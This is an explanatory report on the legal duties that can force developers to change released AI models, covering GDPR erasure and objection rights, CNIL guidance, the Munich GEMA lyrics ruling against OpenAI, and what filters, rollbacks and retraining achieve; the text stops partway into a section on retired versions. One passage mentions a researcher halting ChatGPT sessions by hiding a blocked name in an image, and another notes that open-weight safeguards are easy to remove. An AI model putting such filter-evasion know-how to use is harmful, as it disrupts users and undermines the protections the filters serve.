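# Legal duties to change released AI models and their effect on rollback and version control

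## What can be changed in an AI model after its release?

A developer can restrict, correct, replace or withdraw an AI model after its release, and a growing body of law lets other people demand such changes. In Europe a person can require a company to erase personal data. Copyright holders can ask a court to stop a model from reproducing their work, and some regulators can order a company to destroy a model. The effect of such a demand depends on which part of the product the company changes.

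In a case from Norway, Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, whether it had any information about him. It described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a sentence of 21 years. The crime was invented, but the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct. The privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) and the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* report. OpenAI could respond to the false answer in at least five ways, most of which would leave the model unchanged.

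### The weights and the system around them

A very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, determines how a chatbot responds. The developer sets them by training the model on huge numbers of examples, with an algorithm adjusting the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Shorter rounds of further training then turn the model into a usable assistant.

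An engineer cannot correct a model's entry for Holmen, because its weights contain no such entry. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how data protection rights apply to machine learning, explains that a model holds information only implicitly, spread through its parameters. The model may fail to retain something that was in its training data, and it may also produce statements that were never there. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, adds that each piece of data contributes diffusely to the model and that methods for tracing that contribution are still being researched. The murder story probably mixed a few true details from the training data with a crime assembled from patterns in text about other people.

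Users reach a model's weights only through a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content checks and web access. These surrounding layers all affect the answer, and the provider can change any of them without any training.

A provider can change a released model's system prompt, the written instructions placed before every conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a new system prompt gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality in January 2026.

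Output filters are checks outside the weights that block or edit what the model receives or produces. A filter can be as simple as a list of forbidden names, or it can be an AI system itself. For example, the company Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check interactions for dangerous requests and replies (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Another layer is search, or retrieval, which fetches text from the web or a collection of documents and adds it to the user's question. CNIL warns that people may believe a model contains data about them when the answer came from a search or an attached knowledge base. If another company attached that knowledge base, the complaint has to go to that company.

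Routing determines which model answers a question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses, for each question, between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at greater length. Model names also route requests. Some refer to snapshots, which are fixed, labelled versions of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page presents snapshots as a way for customers to keep performance and behaviour consistent. Other names are pointers. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, "gpt-5.6" points to a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, and "chat-latest" points to a snapshot that the company regularly replaces. Two people who ask about Holmen on the same afternoon may therefore get answers from different weights, and someone who asks again a month later may reach a new model under the old name.

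### Five changes, from the surface inwards

The five changes below are ordered by technical depth, starting with the one that reaches least far into the model. The shallowest change is often the most drastic for users, though.

**Switching the model off.** When the provider stops serving the model, users no longer get the false story about Holmen, or any other answer. The weights stay unaltered on the provider's storage, so the story can return if service resumes. Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users in June 2026 after a US government order, and began restoring general access to Fable 5 less than three weeks later. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again.

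A developer can also withdraw a model from some products while keeping it available in others. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it made no change at that time to its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were products built on the same underlying model with different safeguards, so withdrawing only one would have left the same weights in use under the other name. Anyone who demands that a model be taken offline therefore needs to know which product names and channels give access to it.

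**Rolling back to an earlier snapshot.** In a rollback, the provider moves users from a newer version to an older one without changing the weights of either. The provider can do this only if it has kept the older snapshot and can still serve it. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

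Whether a rollback would help Holmen depends on when the fault appeared. If a recent update had made the model more prone to inventing crimes, the previous snapshot might give a harmless answer. If both snapshots came from the same initial training, the older one could easily produce the same false story or a different one. A rollback would also undo the update's other improvements.

A developer can add a filter after release, as OpenAI appears to have done for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed it. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the problem, and the company agreed to filter out the false statements. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) reports that mentioning Hood's name later made ChatGPT end the conversation with an error message. The name caused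 no such problem in OpenAI's API or on its test site for developers, which is good evidence that the block was in the chatbot and that the model's weights could still produce text about Hood.

A filter of this kind would suppress the murder story wherever the filter runs, but it would also cause problems for other people. One of the blocked names was David Mayer, which many people share, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. (OpenAI called that block a mistake and lifted it.) A researcher also showed that an attacker could halt someone's session by hiding the name in an image. CNIL prefers general rules that keep personal data out of answers over a blacklist of people who have complained, partly because a blacklist can help an outsider work out who is on it.

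Changes to the system prompt and to search, like filters, leave the model's weights unchanged. According to noyb, search ended the false answer about Holmen. ChatGPT began to look people up online when a user asked who they were, and its reply no longer mentioned the murders. Any false information in the weights may still be there. If the search fails, or if another product uses the same model without search, nothing described in the complaint would prevent the model from producing a similar story.

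**Altering the weights.** A developer can fine-tune the existing model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, and noyb has asked the Norwegian authority to order this. Researchers are also developing machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data without retraining the whole model. Both approaches produce a new set of weights. The altered model might respond that it has no information about Holmen, but a differently worded question could still produce the story, since many of these methods suppress information without fully removing it.

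The company also still has the old snapshot unless it deletes it. A careful engineer wants to keep that snapshot in case the new version has problems, but the complainant has reason to want it deleted, because going back to it would restore whatever the alteration had removed.

The most thorough change is to retrain the model from scratch after removing the disputed material from the training data, so that the new weights are computed without it. CNIL regards this as the most effective remedy. Retraining is possible only if the developer still has the training data, and for a leading model it can mean repeating months of work.

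noyb argues that nothing short of retraining the entire model could make Holmen absolutely sure that the output is gone. For memorised material, meaning training data that someone can draw out of the model again, that is a reasonable position. For an invented crime it seems too optimistic. Removing every document about Holmen would probably remove the home town and the children, which made the story so convincing. It would not remove the model's tendency to make up a biography for a name it has barely seen, because that tendency comes from all the other text. Retraining also does nothing to older snapshots or to copies in other hands.

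A company can also agree to keep a person's data or a work out of future training. This common response, called prospective exclusion, is not one of these five because it leaves the released model unchanged. Holmen would see no benefit from it until a new model replaced the one that had produced the story.

### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this applies to hosted models, which run on servers the provider controls. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT, the change applies to everyone who uses it. But anyone can download, copy and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the publisher no longer controls the downloaded copies.

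Google faced this problem in the autumn of 2025 with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. According to Fortune (2025), when asked about rape accusations against the US senator Marsha Blackburn, Gemma allegedly described a sexual scandal from a 1987 election campaign. Blackburn said the model had made up the scandal, along with links to fake news articles. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but left it available to developers, according to Digital Watch's *Google removes Gemma AI model following defamation claims*. In a letter quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), a press release from her office, Blackburn objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, where Google's decision had no effect.

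The letter is a politician's attack on a company, but it agrees with the technical literature on this point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open-weight models as impossible to recall once released, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of their risks as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Blackburn's other argument is weaker. She noted that Gemini, Google's hosted flagship, did not repeat the accusation, and concluded that Google could have prevented it. Perhaps Google could have done so before release, but that does not let it repair the copies of Gemma that other people already hold.

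The publisher of an open-weight model can therefore offer the five changes but can't force users to adopt them. It can close its own website, recommend an older version, supply a filter or publish corrected weights. A user who ignores all of this still has a working copy that can produce the original answer. Some users will also have built new models from their copies, which the publisher may not know about.

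### What can force a change

Six kinds of legal demand recur in disputes over released models. The first three come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

- Erasure: under Article 17, a person can in certain cases require an organisation to delete their personal data.
- Objection: under Article 21, a person can object to the use of their data where the organisation relies on a legitimate interest or the public interest.
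- Withdrawal of consent: under Article 7(3), a person who agreed to the use of their data can take back that agreement at any time.
- Court injunction: a judge orders a company to stop doing something unlawful, such as reproducing a protected text.
- Model deletion order: an authority orders a company to destroy a model because of how the company obtained the training data; this also goes by the name of algorithmic disgorgement.
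- Safety order: a government has a model restricted or withdrawn because it considers the model dangerous.

Holmen's complaint relies on a related GDPR principle, that personal data must be accurate. Defamation suits are another route, but they have so far done little to get models changed. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, followed five disputes over wrongdoing that AI systems had invented. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had won one, Meta had settled another, and two against Google had produced only procedural rulings. The fifth was Hood's, and he never sued. None of the five had led to a court order to change a model.

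Apart from the deletion order, these demands mostly specify a result and leave the company some choice of method. A company that can satisfy a complainant with a name filter has little reason to build anything more thorough. So it is unclear whether AI companies developed the ability to retrain, patch, version and roll back their released models because of legal duties or for their own reasons. For example, OpenAI withdrew the o4-mini snapshot after its own monitoring raised an alarm, and the company mentioned no legal demand.

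It is unclear whether the same capacity would be enough for a safety recall, in which a company withdraws, disables or repairs a released model because it is dangerous. Holmen's complaint concerned one false story about one man, which a filter or a web search could fix, at least on the surface. The order against Anthropic's models took effect immediately, and the company had to cut off every user the same day because it could not reliably tell which users the order covered.

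## When does data protection law require a released model to be changed?

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and none of its articles mentions AI models. A person can use it to have a released model changed only if the weights contain personal data, one of the person's rights applies, the company can find the person in the model, and the cost of the change is not out of proportion to the harm. Even if all four conditions are met, the company may only have to add a filter and can leave the weights unchanged.

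### Rights that can reach a model

The duties in the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that trains a chatbot on personal data and runs it for the public is normally the controller for both activities.

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. Suppose a company trains a model on someone's messages in March, with valid consent, and the person withdraws that consent in June. The March training remains lawful, but from June the company needs another legal ground for anything it still does with the messages. If it has none, the person can demand that the company erase them. This right clearly covers the copy in the training data, but it covers the model only if the weights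 also contain the messages, because storing and running the model would then be a continuing use of them.

A developer that copies text from the public web to train a large model cannot ask everyone who appears in it for consent, so it typically relies on the legal ground of legitimate interest. This ground lets the developer use personal data for a real need, as long as the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that need. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, those people can object for reasons that arise from their particular situation. The developer must then stop using the data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim.

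Article 17 lists the situations in which a person can demand erasure. The main ones are that the company no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent, that an objection has succeeded, or that the company used the data unlawfully. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, scientific research and legal claims, among others. There is no exception for erasure that is difficult or costly, which matters when the only thorough way to erase something is to retrain the model.

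Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, which is the obvious right to use when a chatbot has falsely called someone a murderer. While the company checks whether the data is wrong, the person can demand under Article 18 that the company restrict it, meaning the company may store the data but do very little else with it. Engineers cannot restrict one person's data inside a model's weights, so for a chatbot, restriction probably means blocking the disputed answer.

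After the company corrects or erases data, Article 19 also requires it to tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the weights contain personal data, the recipients would include every business that received a copy of the model.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

All of these rights apply to the training data, but they apply to the model only if its weights contain personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person.

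*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany (HmbBfDI), argues that language models store no personal data. Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into fragments called tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training produces numbers that express how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The same fragments appear in unrelated words, and none of them refers to anybody. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. In the authority's view, neither a token nor a relationship between tokens does.

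Researchers have nevertheless got models to reproduce personal information from their training data. The HmbBfDI replies that an output can match the training data by coincidence. It adds that a deliberate attack takes expertise, money and access to the original data to check the result, and may break German law. The effort and legality of an attack matter because the Court counts only lawful means of identification that do not take disproportionate effort.

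If the HmbBfDI is right, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. Another company could also lawfully use a model that its developer trained unlawfully. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in October 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities coordinate how they apply the GDPR, reached a different conclusion in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, and that someone may be able to extract it. Information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the link.

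An anonymous model falls outside the GDPR, but the EDPB sets a strict test for anonymity. For every person in the training data, there must be an insignificant probability that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model, and an insignificant probability that somebody could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a public model may need more testing than one that only employees can access. A model designed to give out personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot pass. If an authority cannot confirm from the company's documents that the model is anonymous, it can conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

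The EDPB's position is more convincing. A text file also consists of small units that mean nothing individually, yet it can contain personal data. The deciding factor is whether someone can get the information back. The HmbBfDI's practical points are stronger than its argument about small units, but they concern deliberate attacks, and the EDPB notes that ordinary users can obtain personal data by accident. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), also accepts that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

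*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between the other two. It argues that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data that it memorised because they occurred frequently in training, and that the right prompt can retrieve them. This seems the most accurate of the three descriptions, and it fits the EDPB's insistence on examining each model separately.

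In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the law firm Bird & Bird expects this case-by-case approach to lead national authorities to diverge. It counted 16 uses of "case by case" in the opinion and 161 of "may" or "might". CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally do contain personal data, especially about public figures. CNIL (2025) announced that it is working with France's cybersecurity agency and others on PANAME, a software library for assessing whether a model processes personal data.

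The dispute matters much more for retraining than for filters. A person can demand that a chatbot stop producing false statements about them on either the HmbBfDI's or the EDPB's view, but can demand a change to the weights only on the EDPB's. A company that makes its model truly anonymous does not have to meet that demand, and the EDPB accepts that it can then run the model even if the original training was unlawful.

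### CNIL's procedure for a request

CNIL has published practical guidance for companies whose models contain personal data, in a version dated 5 January 2026. A court could disagree with this guidance, but it shows how a major European regulator would probably handle a complaint.

A company that receives a request should first tell the person whether it understands the request to concern the training data, the model or both. If it removes the person's data from the training data but does not change the released model, it should say so. It then has to find out whether the model has memorised anything about the person. CNIL recommends testing a generative model with carefully chosen prompts. If the tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the company should tell the person so.

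Next the company weighs the person's interests against its own freedom to conduct a business. For the person, it considers how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure could do. CNIL specifically mentions hallucinations that attribute a crime to someone or present them as dead. The company's freedom to conduct a business depends on how feasible the remedy is and how much computing, energy, staff and money it would require.

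CNIL gives two examples. In one, a large language model trained on many public sources correctly informs users about the positions that certain public figures hold. One of these figures asks to be erased from the model. Because retraining would be very expensive, the company may in principle refuse. In the other, a company has trained a model on real cases to help insurers. A claimant who had not objected to being in the training data discovers that certain questions bring out details of their financial settlement. The company must in principle propose a solution.

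The examples differ in almost everything, including how private the information is, how large the model is and whether anyone is harmed, so they give little guidance on the cases in between. If a leading chatbot falsely accuses someone of murder, the harm is serious, but the model costs as much to retrain as it does in the public figure's case. Under CNIL's reasoning, the remedy would probably be a filter. CNIL also uses a public figure to illustrate a refusal in the first example, even though models memorise what occurs often and so are most certain to contain data about public figures.

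Retraining is CNIL's preferred remedy, and CNIL allows companies that choose it to collect people's requests and handle them together by retraining periodically.

The ordinary deadlines still apply, so a company must respond to a request as soon as possible and within one month. It can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous, provided that it informs the person, and CNIL accepts the extent of the retraining as a reason for the extension. If the company has not planned a retraining within that time, or cannot complete one, it can use filters until the next retraining. If retraining would be disproportionate, the filters can be permanent.

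CNIL accepts filters only if the company shows that they are effective enough and that people cannot bypass them. The block on Brian Hood's name would have had trouble meeting this standard, since it applied in ChatGPT but not in OpenAI's API. If other businesses run the model in their own products, the developer should give them the means to apply the filter too.

After retraining the model, the company has to supply the updated version to its users. If necessary, it should require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. CNIL also wants the company to encourage recipients of earlier versions to delete them or replace them with the latest one. CNIL considers public announcements of new versions good practice because they let people check whether a company has carried out their requests.

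This is the closest data protection law comes to requiring version control. To follow the advice, a company must know which version each customer uses, which requests each version takes into account and how to move customers from one version to the next. The advice also conflicts with rollback. If an old snapshot contains personal data that the company had to erase, storing the snapshot is a use of that data, so the same duty ought to cover the company's own archive as well as its customers' copies. A promise like Anthropic's to preserve the weights of every released model could then conflict with an erasure request.

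### A request six months before the next retraining

Suppose the insurance claimant writes to the company on 1 March. The company retrains its model twice a year and has just finished, so the next version is due on 1 September.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The claimant asks the company to erase the settlement from the model. |
| 1 April | The one-month deadline expires. By now the company must have acted, refused with reasons, or told the claimant that it needs more time and why. |
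| 1 June | The extended deadline expires. |
| 1 September | The company releases a model that it trained without the claimant's data. |

The last possible deadline is 1 June, three months before the new model arrives, so the company needs a working filter by then. It would be wise to have one by 1 April. Extensions are for work that takes longer than a month, and the company won't retrain anything in April or May. If it can install a filter in a few weeks, it has no good reason to leave the settlement exposed for another two months.

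The company also cannot switch off the filter on 1 September if some customers are still using the old version. It has to keep the filter running wherever the old weights are in use, and it has to keep the claimant's data out of every later training run.

The share of requests that retraining can satisfy within the three-month limit depends on two intervals. Let T be the number of months between one retraining and the next, and let L be the number of months from the day the company finalizes its training data to the day it releases the new model. Each request waits between L and L + T months for a model that takes it into account. If requests arrive evenly through the year, and if L is less than three and T is at least three, the share satisfied in time is (3 − L) / T.

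If a company retrains its model every six months and releases each new version without delay, retraining meets the deadline for half of all requests. A one-month delay before release reduces this to a third. With a delay of three months or more, retraining is too late for every request, no matter how often the company retrains. Because a leading language model can take months to train, its developer will almost never meet the deadline by retraining. The developer normally responds to the legal duty by adding a filter, and retrains the model later, if at all.

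### Can a person insist on retraining?

Bjørn Aslak Juliussen, Jon Petter Rui and Dag Johansen argued in 2023 that Article 17 of the GDPR gives a person a legal basis to request full retraining of a model. Article 17 requires erasure, and they hold that full retraining is the only reliable way to achieve it because no other unlearning method has a theoretically proven guarantee. Graßhoff and colleagues quote their article and contrast it with guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority, which says a very high cost can justify a refusal.

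The text of the GDPR supports Juliussen and colleagues more than CNIL's confident tone suggests. Article 17 mentions cost only in the paragraph about informing other organisations when a company has made data public, and doesn't apply that qualification to the duty to erase. CNIL avoids this problem by treating erasure from a model as mainly a consequence of the right to object, which does involve weighing the person's situation against the company's compelling grounds. This works well for someone who objects to the use of scraped web text, but less well for someone who has withdrawn consent or whose data the company used unlawfully, because Article 17 contains no comparable weighing in those cases.

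The technical half of their argument is easier to challenge. Graßhoff and colleagues report that some unlearning methods also come with formal guarantees, so full retraining may not be the only way to satisfy Article 17. The methods that need less computation only approximate the result of retraining and can leave traces of the data behind.

CNIL's position is stronger on enforcement. The EDPB confirms that an authority can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody has asked. If the company cannot erase only part of the training set, the authority can order it to erase the whole set, the model or both. But any such order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider the risk to people, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It can also consider that the company could fix the violation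 by retraining. A person may therefore have a legal right to retraining that no authority would enforce for a single request.

The EDPB also lists techniques for removing or suppressing personal data after training among the measures a company can take beyond its legal duties. A company that relies on legitimate interest can use such measures to tip the balancing test in its favour. Other examples are a waiting period between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object in time, and an opt-out that requires no reasons. The EDPB adds that some of these measures may be compulsory in particular circumstances, but a company's lawyers could still read the list and conclude that unlearning is optional.

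The campaign group Privacy International rejects this whole approach in its *PI submission to EDPB on AI models*, sent before the EDPB published its opinion. It argues that AI models cannot uphold people's rights under the GDPR, and that regulators must not permit such a technology merely for the sake of innovation. This position is consistent, but it would make most of today's language models unlawful in Europe, and neither CNIL nor the EDPB has been willing to adopt it.

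CNIL warns companies that they may later have to grant requests they can now refuse, if techniques for unlearning or for identifying people improve. This compromise gives companies an incentive not to look for cheap ways to remove data from their models, because a company that finds one loses its best reason for refusing.

### "We cannot identify you in the model"

A company can also avoid the question of cost by replying that it cannot identify the person making the request. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that does not need to identify people for its own purposes has no duty to keep or collect extra data just to identify them, and it may decline to act on a request if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person who made it.

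CNIL accepts that this will often be true of AI models. It writes that a company currently cannot generally identify all the data a model has memorised about a particular person unless that person provides more information. Graßhoff and colleagues consider the argument reasonable under current law but call it a "dangerous loophole" if companies interpret it too broadly.

The loophole is less of an obstacle for people who can already show that a model reveals their data. They have the right to supply more information, and CNIL suggests that a developer could ask them for the prompts that bring out their data. The insurance claimant, for example, can send the questions that revealed the settlement. The loophole is a much bigger obstacle for someone who only suspects that a model has memorised their medical history. That person has to find a revealing prompt without knowing what the training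 data contained, and may have no access to the model if a company uses it internally. Forcing companies to search harder carries its own risk. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that an audit is in effect an attack on the model, which may expose other people's data.

The same principle weakens the duty to keep records. CNIL's guidance allows an organisation that blurs the faces in a set of photographs to discard the originals, even though it can then no longer find the people in them. This protects privacy, because keeping everyone's identity in order to respect their rights creates a new risk. CNIL also says that a company that cannot identify the people in its training data does not need to keep that data to respond to requests, for example by retraining the model. If the company discards the data, it can no longer retrain the model.

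According to CNIL, an organisation does not have to keep identifying data solely so that people can withdraw consent later, provided that it informed them properly and they agreed on that basis. For example, it might have told them when erasure from the model would become impossible. This is honest, but it leaves people with very little protection. Under Article 7(3), they can withdraw consent at any time, but the company can reply that it no longer knows which data was theirs. CNIL lets them help the company identify it, for instance by sending a username or a copy of a photograph, but this is useful only if the company still has something to compare it with.

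CNIL has also become less demanding about records. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), an earlier version of the guidance, required a company that collected data from the web to keep the address of every page it used. The 2026 version treats keeping the addresses as only one possible approach and requires the company to provide whatever information it has about its sources. The earlier version also did not offer a filter as an alternative to retraining or include the example of the public figure whose request a company may refuse. Over eighteen months, CNIL thus kept its advice on periodic retraining and contracts requiring updated versions, but gave companies more ways to avoid updating their models.

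Companies still have some reasons to keep records. CNIL expects enough documentation to demonstrate compliance, and the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training data and its origin. But this documentation can describe a source in general terms, so a company can comply without being able to trace one person's data into one version of a model.

### California's deletion right

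The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also creates a deletion right, in section 1798.105 of the state's Civil Code. The right applies to companies above certain thresholds and covers personal information that a business collected from the consumer. That clearly includes conversations with a chatbot. It seems to exclude a newspaper article about someone that a developer copied from the web, so the right is narrower than the European one for most of a language model's training data.

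California has gone further than Europe on whether a model can itself contain personal data. Under Assembly Bill 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's privacy law, personal information can exist in an AI system that is capable of outputting it. This makes it hard to argue in California, as the HmbBfDI does in Europe, that large language models do not store personal data.

How far a company must go to delete such information is less clear. *How Do You Delete a User From a Model You Already Fine-Tuned?*, from the newsletter Legal Layer, reports that legal commentators in California take the strict view that a business must remove the data from its training set and then make sure the trained model no longer reflects it. It also reports that no California court or regulator has so far required such a deletion from a trained model. Unlike Article 17 of the GDPR, the CCPA contains language about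 disproportionate effort. A company would certainly rely on that language, but nobody has tested whether it would work for a model.

### Changes under discussion in the EU

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, describes two amendments relevant to AI models. Information would no longer be personal data for a company that lacks reasonable means of identifying the person it relates to. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems.

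Neither had become law by mid-2026. In February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) revised the Commission's draft and presented the amendments as simplifying the rules while preserving the same level of protection. In May, negotiators agreed on the part of the package that changes the AI Act, but PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that Parliament was still working on the data protection part. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) describes that part as moving more slowly. The EDPB's 2024 opinion remained the main European reference on whether models contain personal data, and both CNIL's January guidance and Graßhoff and colleagues' June survey rely on it.

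Article 88c would strengthen the legal basis for training, so fewer people could claim that a company used their data unlawfully. More of them would have to rely on the right to object, where CNIL's weighing of costs is best justified. The narrower definition of personal data could help a company whose model contains details about people it cannot name, such as patients in a medical dataset. It would be much less help to the developer of a chatbot that prints a person's full name and home town.

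## What have copyright courts ordered about released models?

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine songs, both in ChatGPT's answers and inside its models. Under data protection law, a company can often leave a model's weights alone because retraining would cost too much, but OpenAI had much less success with that kind of argument in this copyright case. The same court made a similar order against the music generator Suno in July 2026. The best-known cases in England, the United States and India have turned out better for developers.

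### Nine song lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o

GEMA collects royalties in Germany for composers, lyricists and music publishers. It sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs well known in Germany, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on all nine.

According to LG München I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers got their proof by asking ChatGPT for a song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus, the first verse and the second verse. They used GPT-4 and some custom assistants built on GPT-4o. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the text had to come from the weights. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of five songs. For the other four it mixed correct passages with invented ones, but the court still found the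 originals recognisable, based on 15 matching words in the case of "Männer".

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers, partly by describing the custom assistants as experts who knew every lyric. To show how easily a user can steer ChatGPT, OpenAI submitted a prompt made of 13 small riddles, including six times six and the surname of a German goalkeeper. The answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because dictating a lyric word by word is very different from asking what the chorus is. The court also found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

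### Why memorised lyrics counted as a copy

OpenAI argued that its models store no texts. In its view, the weights reflect patterns learned from all the training data together, and no identifiable set of them embodies a particular song. The Hamburg data protection authority uses similar reasoning to argue that language models don't contain personal data.

The court rejected this argument. In German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical help, and EU law covers copies in any form. An MP3 file counts as a copy even though it discards part of the recording, and so does a JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture across the whole file. LG München I held that, for the same reason, it is enough that the weights enable the model to generate recognisable lyrics, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the model the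 lyrics were.

This is a practical test of whether someone can get the text back out, and it is close to the one the European Data Protection Board uses for personal data. The comparison with MP3 is imperfect because a music file plays the same song every time, while ChatGPT sometimes made up a verse. GEMA argued that the weights held the complete lyrics and that the errors came from the randomness the software adds when it picks each word. The court did not need to settle this, because copyright also protects recognisable parts of a lyric.

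OpenAI's other main defence was the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows companies to copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns, unless the rights holder has opted out. The court accepted that the exception applies to AI training and covers the copies a developer makes while assembling the training data. But it held that the exception does not cover copies that remain in the weights, because these serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers have no way of preventing memorisation, the exception does not permit training on protected works at all.

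### No grace period and no option to pay instead

The order prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in language models without GEMA's consent, "as happened in models 4 and 4o", and from reproducing them or making them available in a chatbot's answers. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. The court did not tell OpenAI how to comply. It also did not order the company to destroy the models. GEMA had not asked for destruction, which is a separate claim in German copyright law with an explicit exception for cases where it would be disproportionate.

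OpenAI had told the court that it could not reverse the training, that removing particular content from a trained model was impossible in the current state of research, and that it might have to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany. It also said that it repeatedly adjusts the weights after training to prevent unwanted outputs. These statements are compatible because a developer can make a model less likely to recite a song without removing the song from the model. Such adjustments would help OpenAI comply with the prohibition on outputs, but probably not with the prohibition on copies in the model.

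OpenAI therefore asked for a grace period of at least six months to do the development work. LG München I refused (paragraphs 225 to 229 of the judgment). It left open whether proportionality can limit a copyright injunction, because OpenAI had not shown any hardship beyond what an injunction always causes a defendant. The court gave little weight to the public's interest in the technology, since other companies offer similar models and OpenAI could avoid the injunction by taking a licence.

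The court's last reason was that OpenAI could have trained a new model while the case was running. GEMA had sent it a formal warning on 6 November 2024, just over a year before the judgment, and OpenAI itself said that training a new model takes six months.

Under this reasoning, a developer's time for making changes starts when the complaint arrives. A company that waits for the judgment before planning a replacement may have already used up its grace period. Of the legal demands covered so far, this one gives the strongest reason to keep the means of retraining ready. But the court made replacing a model sound easier than it is. It did not ask what a new model would cost, or how OpenAI would find every copy of nine popular lyrics in a training set taken from the web. Other rights holders could also send warnings at different times about different works.

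OpenAI then asked to pay compensation instead of obeying the injunction. German copyright law allows this if the infringer acted neither deliberately nor negligently and if obeying would cause disproportionate harm. The court found that OpenAI had been at least negligent. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) had shown that OpenAI's GPT-2 memorised parts of its training data. OpenAI had confirmed the matches, and one of its employees was a co-author. The company could not excuse itself by saying that the law was unsettled, and it had not claimed to have taken legal advice. It's difficult to see how any large developer could now use the option to pay, since they all know about memorisation.

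GEMA can enforce the order before the appeal court rules if it provides security of €200,000 for each prohibition. OpenAI wanted a much larger sum, based on the profit it would lose if it had to shut down the models for about 18 months until the appeal hearing. The court said that OpenAI could be expected to limit the loss to six months by training a new model, and that the company had not properly documented its figures.

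### What an order against a retired version requires

OpenAI had withdrawn one of the two models, GPT-4, from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, more than six months before the judgment, and had introduced GPT-5 in August.

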